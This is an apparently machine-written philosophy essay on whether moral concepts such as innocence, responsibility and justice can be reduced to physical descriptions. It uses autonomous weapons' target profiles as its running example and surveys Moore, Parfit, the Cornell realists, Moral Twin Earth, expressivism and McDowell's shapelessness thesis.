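# Whether moral concepts such as innocence, responsibility and justice can be reduced to sharply defined physical descriptions

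## Moral concepts, physical descriptions and what reduction would mean

People use the moral concepts of innocence, responsibility and justice to judge what others have done and what is owed to them. Philosophers in metaethics, the study of what such judgements mean and what (if anything) makes them true, have argued since the start of the twentieth century about whether moral concepts reduce to other kinds of concept. To reduce one kind of concept or property to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other. A demanding version of the question is whether moral concepts reduce to physical descriptions, which use only measurable features such as shape, position, movement or temperature, and contain no words for morality or states of mind. Some philosophers hold that no physical description, however detailed, can state what innocence is. Others think that such a description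 must exist, even if nobody ever writes it down.

Most people follow the moral rule against intentionally killing the innocent without ever having to define "innocent". A device that senses only heat, shape and movement would need a definition, and such devices already exist as weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes them in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once a person has switched on such a weapon, it compares its sensor readings with a stored "target profile", for instance the infrared signature and speed of one type of military vehicle, and fires when they match.

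Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are easier to identify as lawful targets than people are. The law forbids attacks on civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, and on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. But the ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can look alike to a sensor. In its other, harder example, two civilians steal weapons from a military base, one for his own profit and one to help the enemy. Only the second loses his protection from attack, and only for as long as he is taking part.

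To follow the rule, the device would need a description of what its sensors measure that picks out the same people as the word "innocent". (Legal protection and moral innocence differ slightly, but they are close enough to show the difficulty.) A better camera might settle the case of the two soldiers, because hands and rifles have positions. But the thieves differ in their aims, which a camera can't detect because they have no shape or temperature.

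### Five ways to tie a description to a concept

There are at least five possibilities for how closely a physical description would have to be tied to a moral concept to count as a reduction of it, and it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

The closest relation between a moral concept and a physical description would be sameness of meaning. For example, anyone who understands "triangle" and "three-sided polygon" can see that they mean the same thing without measuring any triangles. In *Reductionism in Ethics*, Heathwood (2013) calls the view that moral words have non-moral equivalents of this sort analytic reductionism. On this view, "morally right" might mean "maximises happiness". If "innocent" had a physical synonym, the engineer could find it by looking up what the word means.

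Sameness of property is a weaker relation than sameness of meaning. Water is H2O, but nobody could have learned this by thinking hard about the word "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that before modern chemistry most people used the word perfectly well without knowing that water is H2O. They had the concept of water, which is what a person grasps when they understand the word. A property is a feature of things in the world, and two different concepts can pick out the same one. In ethics, for example, Plato held that a just person is one whose soul is in harmony, with each part doing its proper work. Kyle, in *Justice, thick versus thin*, observes that even if Plato was right, this would show at best that the two concepts stand for one property, not that "just" means "harmonious in soul".

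Heathwood calls this second kind of reduction synthetic. It allows the same fact to be both moral and non-moral, because he counts a fact as non-moral if somebody could express it in non-moral words. He adds that identity runs both ways (if water is H2O, H2O is water), whereas reduction is supposed to run one way, from the puzzling thing to the familiar one. So reduction must be more than identity, though the identity claim is its core.

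The next possibility is necessary co-extension, where two concepts apply to exactly the same things in every possible circumstance. A circle with a radius of one metre must have an area of π square metres, and vice versa, yet a radius is a length and an area is not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same example and adds that area and radius cannot each fix the other. Philosophers dispute whether properties that necessarily go together are ever really two properties, and one well-known argument for reduction, the argument from supervenience, depends on the answer. The engineer does not need to settle this, because a description that necessarily covered all and only the innocent would work for the device whether or not it stated what innocence is.

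A reliable correlation requires even less. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2017) describes a spam filter that discards messages containing "lottery winner" and then detects that the word "Nigeria" is also disproportionately common in spam. The filter may catch most spam, but containing "Nigeria" is not what makes a message spam. An honest letter from a cousin in Lagos may contain the word, and a spammer who hears about the filter can leave it out. Correlations hold under certain conditions and tend to fail when someone gains by breaking them.

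Last, a person can stipulate that one thing will stand in for another. *Target profiles* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, gives an example. Anti-personnel mines are intended for people, but in a common design any weight above 10 kilograms sets the mine off. The designer needed a threshold that a spring could register and chose this one. Weighing more than 10 kilograms does not make something a person, and it is not a very reliable sign of one, since vehicles and large animals weigh more than that too.

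Each closer tie implies the looser ones, down to correlation, because words with the same meaning pick out the same property (if they pick out any), and one property cannot have two sets of instances. The looser ties do not imply the closer ones. A stipulation guarantees none of these ties, because people can make one whether or not any correlation exists.

Showing that moral concepts cannot be reduced to physical descriptions leaves open whether moral properties reliably correlate with non-moral ones. Miller (2025) denies that moral concepts and properties reduce to physical ones, and adds that, given this, there is in all likelihood no robust correlation between moral properties and non-moral proxies either. The second claim is separate from the first, since spam does not reduce to a list of words and spam filters still work. Innocence may be harder to identify by proxy than spam, but that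 needs its own argument.

### Physical, descriptive, evaluative

"Non-moral" is also a wider category than "physical". Philosophers usually contrast evaluative terms, such as "good" and "wrong", with descriptive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold", "unequal in income" and "painful" as examples of descriptive terms. None of these praises or condemns anything, but only "square" and "gold" belong in a physical description in the narrow sense, because income depends on money, contracts and employers, and pain is a state of mind.

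The two thieves differ in intention, which is a descriptive fact but not a physical one in that sense. The device therefore faces a problem before any moral question comes up. It would have to derive aims from movements, and then innocence from aims, and somebody might think that only one of those steps is possible. A theory that reduced justice to some pattern in people's incomes would likewise be a reduction to the descriptive. Income would still have to be defined in terms of shape and movement, which few people would want to attempt.

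The line between description and evaluation is not sharp either. According to the same entry, the philosopher Frank Jackson suggests, roughly, listing the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the "is"/"ought" contrast and counting all others as evaluative. He concedes that it may be vague where a word like "honest" belongs.

"Honest" is awkward because it seems to describe and evaluate at once. In 1985 Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick". Thin concepts, such as wrong, good and ought, mainly evaluate. Someone who calls an act wrong condemns it but tells the listener almost nothing about what happened. Thick concepts, such as cruel or selfish, also describe. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person put himself ahead of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of choosing the word "murder"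 over "killing", which seems both to state a fact and to pass judgement on it. Thick concepts look easier to reduce because they already contain so much description, but philosophers disagree sharply about whether that description can be separated from the evaluation and still cover the right cases.

### Supervenience

Both sides of the dispute mostly accept supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement would violate supervenience if it matched the first in every non-moral detail, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and the consequences for everyone, but was right. Almost everyone's reaction is that such a pair is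 impossible. Supervenience does allow one lie to be permissible and another not, provided that something else differs, such as what the liars intended.

More exactly, the strong form of the principle is that, necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, then it has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. A weaker form drops the second "necessarily", and so permits one possible world in which the right acts are always those that maximise happiness and another in which they are always those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. The strong form does not allow both worlds to be possible. For the bank manager, though, G might be the entire non-moral story of the embezzlement, and the principle does not guarantee that G can be described briefly or that the Gs for different wrong acts will have anything in common.

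Philosophers disagree about what belongs in the base. They have proposed the natural facts, the non-ethical facts and the descriptive facts, and each proposal has difficulties. The base clearly has to be wide. If it contained only what a weapon's sensors register, the two thieves would be a counterexample. Adding every detail of the person's body at that moment would not be enough either. A perfect counterfeit dollar matches a real one in every ink mark but is still counterfeit because of who printed it and where. Innocence seems similar, since it depends on what somebody did last week as well as on how he is standing now.

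Supervenience is much weaker than reduction, because it means only that two sets of facts vary together and doesn't explain why. It can hold even between unrelated facts. For example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because a fact that never changes cannot change without the colour changing too. Opponents of reduction can therefore accept supervenience, which is why *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* warns against using it to define the reductionist side. Not everyone accepts it, however. In *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience*, Bedke (2025) notes that philosophers have counted it among the least controversial principles in ethics, but that an increasingly popular view appears to be incompatible with it.

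### Vague is not the same as irreducible

Whether a concept is reducible is a separate question from whether it is sharply defined. A heap of sand is entirely physical, since it is just grains lying on top of each other, but "heap" is vague because no particular number of grains turns a few grains into a heap.

Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, a rule that is easy to apply because it depends only on age. But maturity is not the same as age, and some sixteen-year-olds are more mature than some thirty-year-olds. Legislators who set the age limit have replaced a vague concept with a sharp one, without defining the vague one. Even a sharp moral concept would not have to be physical. A philosopher could hold that every act is either wrong or not wrong, with no borderline cases, and also that wrongness is not physical.

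The two questions get confused in practice. Miller (2019), in *Machine Learning, Ethics and Law*, doubts that anyone can put the principles of war into sharp physical rules. He argues that the moral does not reduce to the physical or, at least, that reliable and precise correlations between them are lacking. To illustrate the lack, he says that "innocent civilian is a vague notion" and that terrorists work hard to avoid identification. This combines three different obstacles. Lawmakers can deal with vagueness by drawing a line, and better intelligence can deal with people who hide, but neither would remove irreducibility, if it exists. The ICRC writes that judgements about who is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". A convinced reductionist could agree, since many physical things, such as heaps, have no formula that anyone could program.

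### Three test cases

Miller names innocence, responsibility and justice among the moral properties that he thinks computers cannot recognise. They are useful to test because each is difficult in a different way. Innocence has a large body of law around it, and it depends on what people have done and are trying to do, which sensors are worst at detecting. Responsibility seems partly physical. In Miller's example, a volcano can be causally responsible for a death, and so can a robot, but he thinks neither can be morally responsible for one. The question is what moral responsibility adds to causal responsibility.

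Justice is the hardest to classify as thick or thin. Samuel Scheffler used it in 1987 to object to Williams's division, because it seems too general to be thick and too closely tied to facts to be thin. Williams later agreed that it falls between the two, though Kyle finds his reasons unconvincing. Kyle also quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1958 that anyone who disputes that it is unjust to punish a man for something he is known not to have done is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means. If she is right, at least one description is tied to injustice by meaning alone, which is the closest of all the ties. But that description involves courts, punishment and what people know, which are far from physical properties such as heat, shape and movement.

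## The view that moral properties are of a different kind from physical ones

Opponents of reduction often start from an argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore concluded that "good" stands for a simple, indefinable property, and he accused those who tried to define it of committing "the naturalistic fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument works equally well for "ought", "right" and "duty".

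### The open question argument

Moore applies the argument to a definition he finds fairly plausible, that to be good is to be "that which we desire to desire". On this definition, a cigarette is not good merely because a smoker desires it, since she may wish that she didn't. If we do desire to desire something, A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were correct, that question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore thinks that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. Philosophers now usually put the point more simply, by saying that a sensible person might ask "We desire to desire this, but is it good?" but would not ask "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"

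Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, finds three premises in the argument. For this definition they are:

1. "Is what we desire to desire good?" is an open question, because somebody can understand all the words without knowing that the answer is yes.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see that they do by reflecting on them.
3. The meaning of a word such as "good" is the property it stands for, so two words with different meanings stand for two different properties.

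The first two premises imply that "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". Together with the third, they imply that goodness is not the property of being what we desire to desire. Moore expected every other definition to fail in the same way, though he tried only a few.

Moore's argument does not depend on anything special about desire. The question "His hands are empty and above his head, but is he innocent?" is plainly open too. But "innocent" has more content than "good", and some questions about it seem closed, such as "He had nothing to do with the theft, but is he innocent of it?" Anscombe's example of unjust punishment works in the same way. Moore's argument therefore seems much stronger against physical definitions of innocence and justice than against descriptive ones.

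William Frankena, in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), objected that Moore begs the question. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, explains the charge as follows. If an open question is one that the meanings of the words do not settle, then only people who already reject the definition will agree that the question is open. Someone who accepts the definition will reply that the question is closed and that Moore hasn't noticed. Pigden thinks Moore is not guilty of this. One way to avoid begging the question is to treat openness as a fact about speakers, who understand both expressions and still doubt whether they apply to the same things. A defender of the definition can accept that people have such doubts.

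But then the argument needs the premise that sameness of meaning is always obvious on reflection, and that premise is false. A child can sort circles from ovals for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. If correct definitions were always obvious, no definition could teach anything to a person who already used the word. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis, and Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts, recognised it and never solved it. By 1989 David Lewis felt free to defend a version of the very definition that Moore had attacked. "I am the person Moore warned you against," he joked before reading his paper. (Pigden argues that Moore's real target was Bertrand Russell, who had proposed the definition in 1897 to a secret Cambridge society.)

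Pigden defends a weaker argument, that if some competent speakers find it evident that a thing could be X without being good, this is evidence, though not proof, that "good" does not mean X. In his example from science fiction, aliens see humanity as a slime spreading through the galaxy, and a reader may briefly agree that it would be good if humans died out. Yet even ideal human beings would presumably never desire to desire that, so we can at least conceive of something being good without it being what we desire to desire. This argument must be applied to each definition separately, and a sufficiently clever definition might survive it.

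The third premise is just as weak. A student who knows the words "water" and "H2O" can still find it an open question whether water is H2O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise be some natural property even if no scientific expression means "good". According to Pigden, Bob Durrant was perhaps the first to point out, in 1970, that Moore needs this premise and is not entitled to assume it.

Some people do commit something like the fallacy Moore had in mind. Moore complained of moralists who say that "good" means "more evolved" and then urge everyone to prefer what is more evolved because it is better. If their definition is right, they have only said that the more evolved is the more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to do anything. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, takes Moore to have exposed this inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. A weapons engineer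 could make the same mistake. If she defines an innocent person as one with no rifle-shaped object in view, she can't add that the weapon should spare such people *because* they are innocent, since by her definition that only repeats that no rifle-shaped object is in view.

### The normativity objection

Derek Parfit thought that moral properties could not be natural ones, even in the way that water is H2O. His objection is about normative facts, which are facts about what somebody ought to do or has reason to do. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compares identifying such a fact with a psychological or causal one to identifying rivers with sonnets. *What Normativity Cannot Be* (Bedke 2020) discusses another of his comparisons, which is about heat. Physicists found that heat is the movement of molecules, but they could not have found that it is a shade of blue, and we can know this without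 an experiment.

This objection is hard to assess because it rests heavily on the impression that moral and physical properties are different. Water and H2O may once have seemed different too. Bedke thinks the best version of the objection also needs the claim that normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they ascribe. The concept of water does not reveal what water is, so chemists had to discover that it is H2O. If the concept of a reason does reveal what a reason is, then anyone who understands it knows enough to see that a reason could not turn out to be a movement of molecules. Bedke calls this claim about normative concepts highly controversial, and it is not obvious why moral concepts should reveal so much more than the concept of water.

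Francén and Moberger (2023), in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*, raise another difficulty. If "natural" means "open to empirical investigation", then facts about prime numbers are not natural. But the fact that seven is prime gives nobody a reason to do anything, and it seems just as unlike a moral requirement as any fact about molecules. Parfit himself says that justice could not be the number 4. So if a deep difference shows that moral facts are not natural, an equally deep difference shows that they are not non-natural either, which would leave no moral facts at all. A non-naturalist may reply that moral facts form a category of their own, but Francén and Moberger do not think this saves the argument.

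McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, defend a conclusion like Parfit's but rely less on the impression. In one of their examples, Eve has a headache and Al has an aspirin that would relieve it. This is an ordinary descriptive fact, and it is a reason for Al to give her the aspirin. They deny that the further fact, that it *is a reason*, is also descriptive. They make the same point about logic. If a hunter knows that the quarry went left or right, and that it did not go right, he has reason to conclude that it went left. The fact that his premises support this conclusion is not itself a fact about the quarry. Anyone who finds irreducible reasons for action mysterious should therefore find reasons for belief mysterious too.

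McNaughton and Rawling also argue that the problem does not depend on whether moral words follow a descriptive pattern. Many opponents of reduction hold that they follow none, a thesis called shapelessness. McNaughton and Rawling instead suppose a very simple pattern, that people have reason to do exactly those things that increase general happiness. Following Parfit, they point out that "A has reason to do it" and "it increases happiness" might then have the same meaning, state the same fact, or merely apply to the same actions.

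They argue that the properties are merely co-extensive, not identical, since if one property holds because of another, there must be two properties. Suppose, for example, that Anne's reading to Betty would please them both and affect nobody else. Then Anne has a reason to read to Betty because it would increase happiness.

A reductionist can reply that "because" does not always connect two different properties. A figure is a square because it has four equal sides and four right angles, yet being a square is surely nothing over and above having them. We would need a theory of properties to tell when "because" does connect different properties, and McNaughton and Rawling admit they have no such theory. They also admit that the two sides may be unable to do more than express disbelief at each other's views. Even so, they show that finding a perfect pattern would not by itself prove a reduction.

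### Natural but not reducible

In the 1980s, Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink, often called the Cornell realists, rejected both reducing moral properties to physical ones and placing them outside nature. They hold that moral properties are natural and that people learn about them in much the same way as they learn about the rest of the world, but that moral terms need no translation into physics.

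Hearts are a useful comparison. A human heart has four chambers, a fish's has two, and an insect's is a long tube. They are all hearts because they pump blood or something like it. Someone who described them only by shape and material would have no reason to group them together, but that doesn't make hearts supernatural. McNaughton and Rawling make the same point with tin openers, which are physical objects although physics has no category for them. Boyd compared goodness to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of features that tend to occur together, though a particular animal may lack some of them. He thought that goodness was a similar cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and that these usually support one another.

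The main evidence offered for the view that moral properties are natural is that they cause things. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that nobody needs moral facts to explain what people observe. If a passer-by sees children setting fire to a cat and judges it wrong, her upbringing explains her judgement whether or not the act really is wrong. Sturgeon replied that people often give moral explanations and that many of them are good. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, since he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. A sceptic will say that hatred and ambition explain his actions, and that calling him depraved only adds condemnation. But a similar objection would apply to explanations that mention hearts. A heart pumps blood entirely through the action of its molecules, yet doctors still explain deaths by heart failure.

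It is less clear how a moral property relates to the physical features underneath it. Brink compares it to a table, which consists of particles but is not identical with them, since it could survive the loss of a few. McNaughton and Rawling find this hard to understand. One can imagine the same table made of slightly different particles, but a property is not an object that someone could find in another possible world and take apart. Brink could say more simply that certain natural features make an act unjust, and quite different features could have done so. McNaughton and Rawling would more or less agree, but would not call injustice natural. They and Brink would still disagree, mostly over whether injustice itself causes and explains anything, and whether that would be enough to make it natural.

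### Moral Twin Earth

If "good" has no definition in scientific terms, the Cornell realists need another account of how the word refers to a natural property. Boyd adapts the usual account of "water". Roughly, a word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. H2O regulated people's use of "water" long before chemists identified it. Geirsson explains in *Moral Twin Earth* that this gives a moral realist a fairly direct answer to Moore, because the true account of goodness could be something people discover rather than a definition they already know.

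Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in a series of papers that includes *Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (1992). Their thought experiment adapts one by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the clear liquid that fills the lakes and comes out of the taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O, but the inhabitants call it "water". When a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and her host says "water is not H2O", most people think both are right and are talking about different liquids.

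Horgan and Timmons then describe Moral Twin Earth, a planet whose people use "good" and "right" as we do, to praise, to criticise and to decide how to act. But a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose that on Earth the property is producing the best consequences overall, and that on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to certain duties, roughly of the kind Kant described. The difference arises because the people of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

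If breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, the visitor from Earth would say that breaking it is right, and her host would say that it is not. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to one property when she uses it and another when he does, so both can be speaking the truth, as they were about water. This seems mistaken. As the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) puts it, we think that we disagree with our Kantian counterparts and are not merely talking past them. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer in the way that "water" does.

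Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that this argument fails, and Jorn Sonderholm tried in 2013 to show that the reactions it depends on are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons answered him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow argue that such disagreements between communities create no special problem for analytic naturalists, who hold that moral words have natural definitions. Even if the Twin Earth argument succeeds, it is about reference and counts against only one account of how "right" gets its meaning. A naturalist might find a better one.

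Another version of the problem does not depend on meaning. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor who knows all the truths about both what is right in our sense and what is right in theirs, but still has to decide which of the two to act on. McNaughton and Rawling make the related point that if "right" became a purely descriptive word, people would need a new word for asking what they ought to do. This seems to be why Moore's question felt open, since someone who asks whether what we desire to desire is good usually wants to know whether to pursue it.

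### Attitudes instead of properties

Expressivists, or non-cognitivists, explain the open question by saying that moral words do not describe anything. According to Sinclair, this view developed from dissatisfaction with Moore's claim that goodness is a simple, non-natural property, which seemed to require implausible metaphysics and to leave it unclear how anyone could know about such a property. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express emotions, and R. M. Hare that they are closer to commands. If either was right, "wrong" has no physical synonym for much the same reason that "hurrah" has none. A listener can accept a description of an act and still either condemn the act or not, so the moral question stays open however long the description is.

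The theory explains Moral Twin Earth equally well. The visitor recommends breaking the promise and her host condemns it, so their attitudes conflict no matter which properties regulate their use of moral words. *Good on Twin Earth* describes Horgan and Timmons as using the thought experiment to defend non-cognitivism. Expressivists can also explain supervenience without appealing to moral properties. On Hare's view, someone who condemned one embezzlement and approved of another exactly like it would be prescribing inconsistently.

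Expressivism has more trouble with sentences that use a moral word without expressing the attitude. A person who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" has not condemned lying. Yet if he adds that lying is wrong, it follows that getting your brother to lie is wrong, which suggests that "wrong" means the same in both statements. Peter Geach raised this problem in the 1960s, and expressivists have worked on it since.

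The other difficulty is whether attitudes can be correct. In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit retells Hare's story of a young Swiss guest who read Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express one's concern about it, and that since he was concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks this misses the guest's worry, because he could care about things and still wonder whether any of them was worth caring about. Later expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain how people who only express attitudes can still speak of moral truth and error, but Parfit remained unconvinced and called both naturalism and non-cognitivism "close to Nihilism".

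Expressivism also explains little about which acts people condemn. Most people condemn shooting a soldier who is laying down his rifle, but not one who is raising it. Calling their reaction an attitude does not explain what they are reacting to.

### What this leaves for a physical test

Moore's opponents have conceded a good deal about meaning. No one has produced a physical phrase that is close to synonymous with "innocent", and the weaker version of the open question argument gives some reason to doubt that anyone will. The arguments that moral properties differ from physical ones are much less decisive. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, so a difference in meaning does not establish a difference in property. The further arguments depend on disputed views about what a property is or how much a moral concept reveals about the property it refers to.

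Even if moral properties are of a different kind from physical ones, a physical test might still pick out the right cases. Moore allowed that what we desire to desire might always be good, and even that everything good might be something we desire to desire, though he doubted it. In McNaughton and Rawling's imaginary case, a device that measured happiness perfectly would detect every reason for action.

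The Cornell realists' comparison with biology gives some reason to be cautious about physical tests for innocence. A doctor can usually tell that a patient's heart is working by feeling for a pulse, because hearts normally work by beating. But some mechanical pumps move blood continuously, and people who depend on them may have no pulse that a doctor can feel. A physical test for innocence could similarly be accurate for years and then fail when somebody was innocent in a way its designers had never encountered. How often that would happen depends on how much the physical signs of innocence vary, and someone could accept Moore's argument or Parfit's without knowing this.

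## The view that moral terms follow no physical pattern

The philosopher John McDowell argues in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) and "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that the acts people correctly call kind or cruel need have nothing in common that anyone could state without using moral or other evaluative words. Most of the later discussion goes back to a few pages of these papers. McDowell was not thinking of physical descriptions in particular, but they contain no evaluative words, so if he is right, the acts need not share a physical pattern either.

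### The outsider

In 1981 McDowell argued against the idea that a moral judgement has two separable parts, in which a person first notices a feature the act has regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and then adds an attitude. Some words could work like this. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* retells Allan Gibbard's example of a tribe called the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" if it is the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such acts. An anthropologist could learn to use "gopa" perfectly by observing these killings, even if she found them repellent.

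McDowell doubts that she could learn "kind" or "courageous" in the same way. She would not have to share the community's admiration for courageous people, but she would at least have to try to understand what they admire. If the two parts of the judgement could always be separated, she could skip that step and still predict which new acts the community would call courageous.

Cruelty shows how hard it would be to find a physical pattern behind a moral term. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person, and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain but isn't cruel. Suppose a teacher reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class. Anyone who knows what cruelty is will call this cruel too, but an outsider who has recorded only movements and sounds has very little basis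 for classifying it. If she guesses that cruelty is causing pain, she will wrongly include the doctor. If she then excludes pain that benefits the sufferer, she will still include a woman who breaks off her engagement.

Croom defends McDowell with a similar case. Suppose the descriptive part of "courageous" is showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a room to quiet them so that he can read fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. Adding that the determination must be "appropriate" would only put an evaluation back into the definition.

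Philosophers call this argument against disentangling the "disentangling argument". It is not very strong as it stands, because the example of the man with the babies shows only that one short description of courage fails, and an opponent will offer a longer one. McDowell needs some reason to think that the description might always need further correction.

### Going on in the same way

For this he turns to Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, and cannot see that he has made a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both what the teacher meant and what the pupil went on to do. Asking him earlier what he was doing would not have helped, because he would have said he was adding 2 each time. So no finite stretch of behaviour shows that somebody has a mental mechanism that will produce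 the right numbers for ever.

McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that an ordinary pupil will write 1002 after 1000 when told to keep adding 2. But he thinks this confidence rests on the fact that people with a similar nature and training find the same things similar. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who lists some of what people share, including their sense of humour and of what is outrageous or counts as a rebuke. Cavell found it terrifying that language depends on nothing more than this. McDowell thinks the terror goes away once we stop trying to look at our own practices from outside.

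Arithmetic has formulas, but a formula guides only people who already agree about what following it involves. McDowell concludes that moral judgement need not be any less rational for lacking one. Two people may argue about a hard case until one of them can only say "Don't you see?" McDowell thinks she may be seeing the case correctly, even if she has no unstated formula in mind, and that she need not have merely decided what to say. She can still offer comparisons and talk about the point of the concept, and these are real arguments even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does.

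This leads to uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of rules yields the right moral verdict in every case. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes one person's right to something matters more than whether another person will be upset. McDowell thinks that if she wrote down her whole view of how to live as a set of rules, however subtle, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because her view was never one that a set of rules could capture.

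The claim that ethics cannot be codified seems true to most people's experience of rules, but Wittgenstein's example of the pupil does not establish it. The argument from that example also applies to adding 2, which is as codifiable as anything could be. At most, the argument removes the objection that without a statable principle, moral judgements would have nothing to be consistent with. For the claim itself, McDowell relies on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on the reader's agreement.

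He does have something to say about learning. Children see a few examples of kindness, hear a little talk about them, and go on to recognise new ones. If there were a hidden formula, they would have to guess it from the same few examples, which is no easier to explain. (Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith draw the opposite conclusion, that people could not learn moral terms from examples unless there were a pattern to learn.)

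### Shapelessness and uncodifiability

Simon Blackburn, the expressivist, named McDowell's idea "shapelessness". Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that the shape of a concept is whatever all the things that fall under it really have in common. Cruel acts have an evaluative shape, since they are all cruel, but according to the thesis they have no non-evaluative shape.

Väyrynen's more exact statement of the shapelessness thesis covers everything, actual and possible, to which a moral term correctly applies. It holds that these things have no similarity that somebody could understand in independent, non-evaluative terms, whether or not the similarity was supposed to be part of the term's meaning. The last clause matters because things can share a nature that is not part of the word's meaning, as samples of water do. If the thesis were only about meaning, someone who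 thought that wrongness was a natural property awaiting discovery could accept it, so it has to imply that even someone with a finished moral theory would find no pattern. It also has to exclude patterns too long for anyone to write down, since those would still be patterns.

Supervenience does not refute the thesis. Given that principle, one could imagine an endless list of complete descriptions, one for each possible cruel act, joined by "or". The list would cover the right acts, but McDowell argues that there may be no way to say why exactly these acts are on it, except that they are all cruel. A reductionist may reply that the list itself describes a property. Roberts accepts that defenders of shapelessness need a theory of properties that rules this out, and several have tried to supply one.

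She also thinks that shapelessness weakens supervenience. Two remarks might have the same wording, tone and immediate setting, yet only one might be tactful, because of something further away. If nobody can say in advance what might matter, the only way to guarantee the same verdict is to require that everything else in the world be the same too. Supervenience would still hold between whole worlds, but it would imply almost nothing about individual acts.

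Uncodifiability is a thesis about rules, and it neither implies shapelessness nor follows from it. A term could have a shape too complicated for any finite set of rules to capture. Conversely, a rule can use a shapeless term. "Never be cruel" is useful advice even if cruelty has no non-evaluative shape, though only to someone who can recognise cruelty. Väyrynen adds that there might be many rough principles about cruelty, each of which holds if all else is equal, with nothing to unite them. Because such principles could be true and useful without adding up to a shape, he doubts Roberts's view that shapelessness leads to particularism, which she defines as the view that no true and useful general principles tell us what an act must be like to be, say, tactful.

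McDowell's followers usually discuss kindness, courage and cruelty. Innocence may be a little different because it is partly negative. Somebody is innocent of a theft if he did not commit it or help with it, which sounds almost like a definition. But a taking is a theft only if the thing belonged to someone else and the taker had no right to it, so innocence would be shapeless to whatever extent ownership and rights are.

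### Holism

According to Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. An example in Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) seems to illustrate this. When a young child desperately wants some chocolate, it might be cruel not to share it with her. If her teeth are at risk, refusing may be kind. But if somebody has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it may be kinder to share after all.

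These changes do not yet establish holism, because the child's longing may still count in favour of sharing even when the risk to her teeth outweighs it. Holism requires the longing to count for sharing in some cases and against it in others. Suppose that she wants this particular piece because it is her brother's and she would enjoy watching him cry. Her longing is then a reason not to give it to her, and the more she wants it on those grounds, the stronger that reason is.

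An opponent of holism will say that this describes the original reason carelessly, because the reason to share was a *harmless* wish for chocolate, and a harmless wish always counts in favour. The holist can reply with a case in which the child has asked her father to help her go a week without chocolate. Her craving is still harmless, but she has asked him to ignore it, so it arguably gives him no reason to share. The opponent can then add another qualification, and the holist can look for another exception.

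Even if the holist is right about every example, there may still be a pattern. The changes might follow a rule, for instance that a wish counts in favour unless it is a wish for somebody else's loss or the person has asked others to disregard it. Holism supports shapelessness only if nobody could state a limit to the list of exceptions, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

### Shapeless reactions

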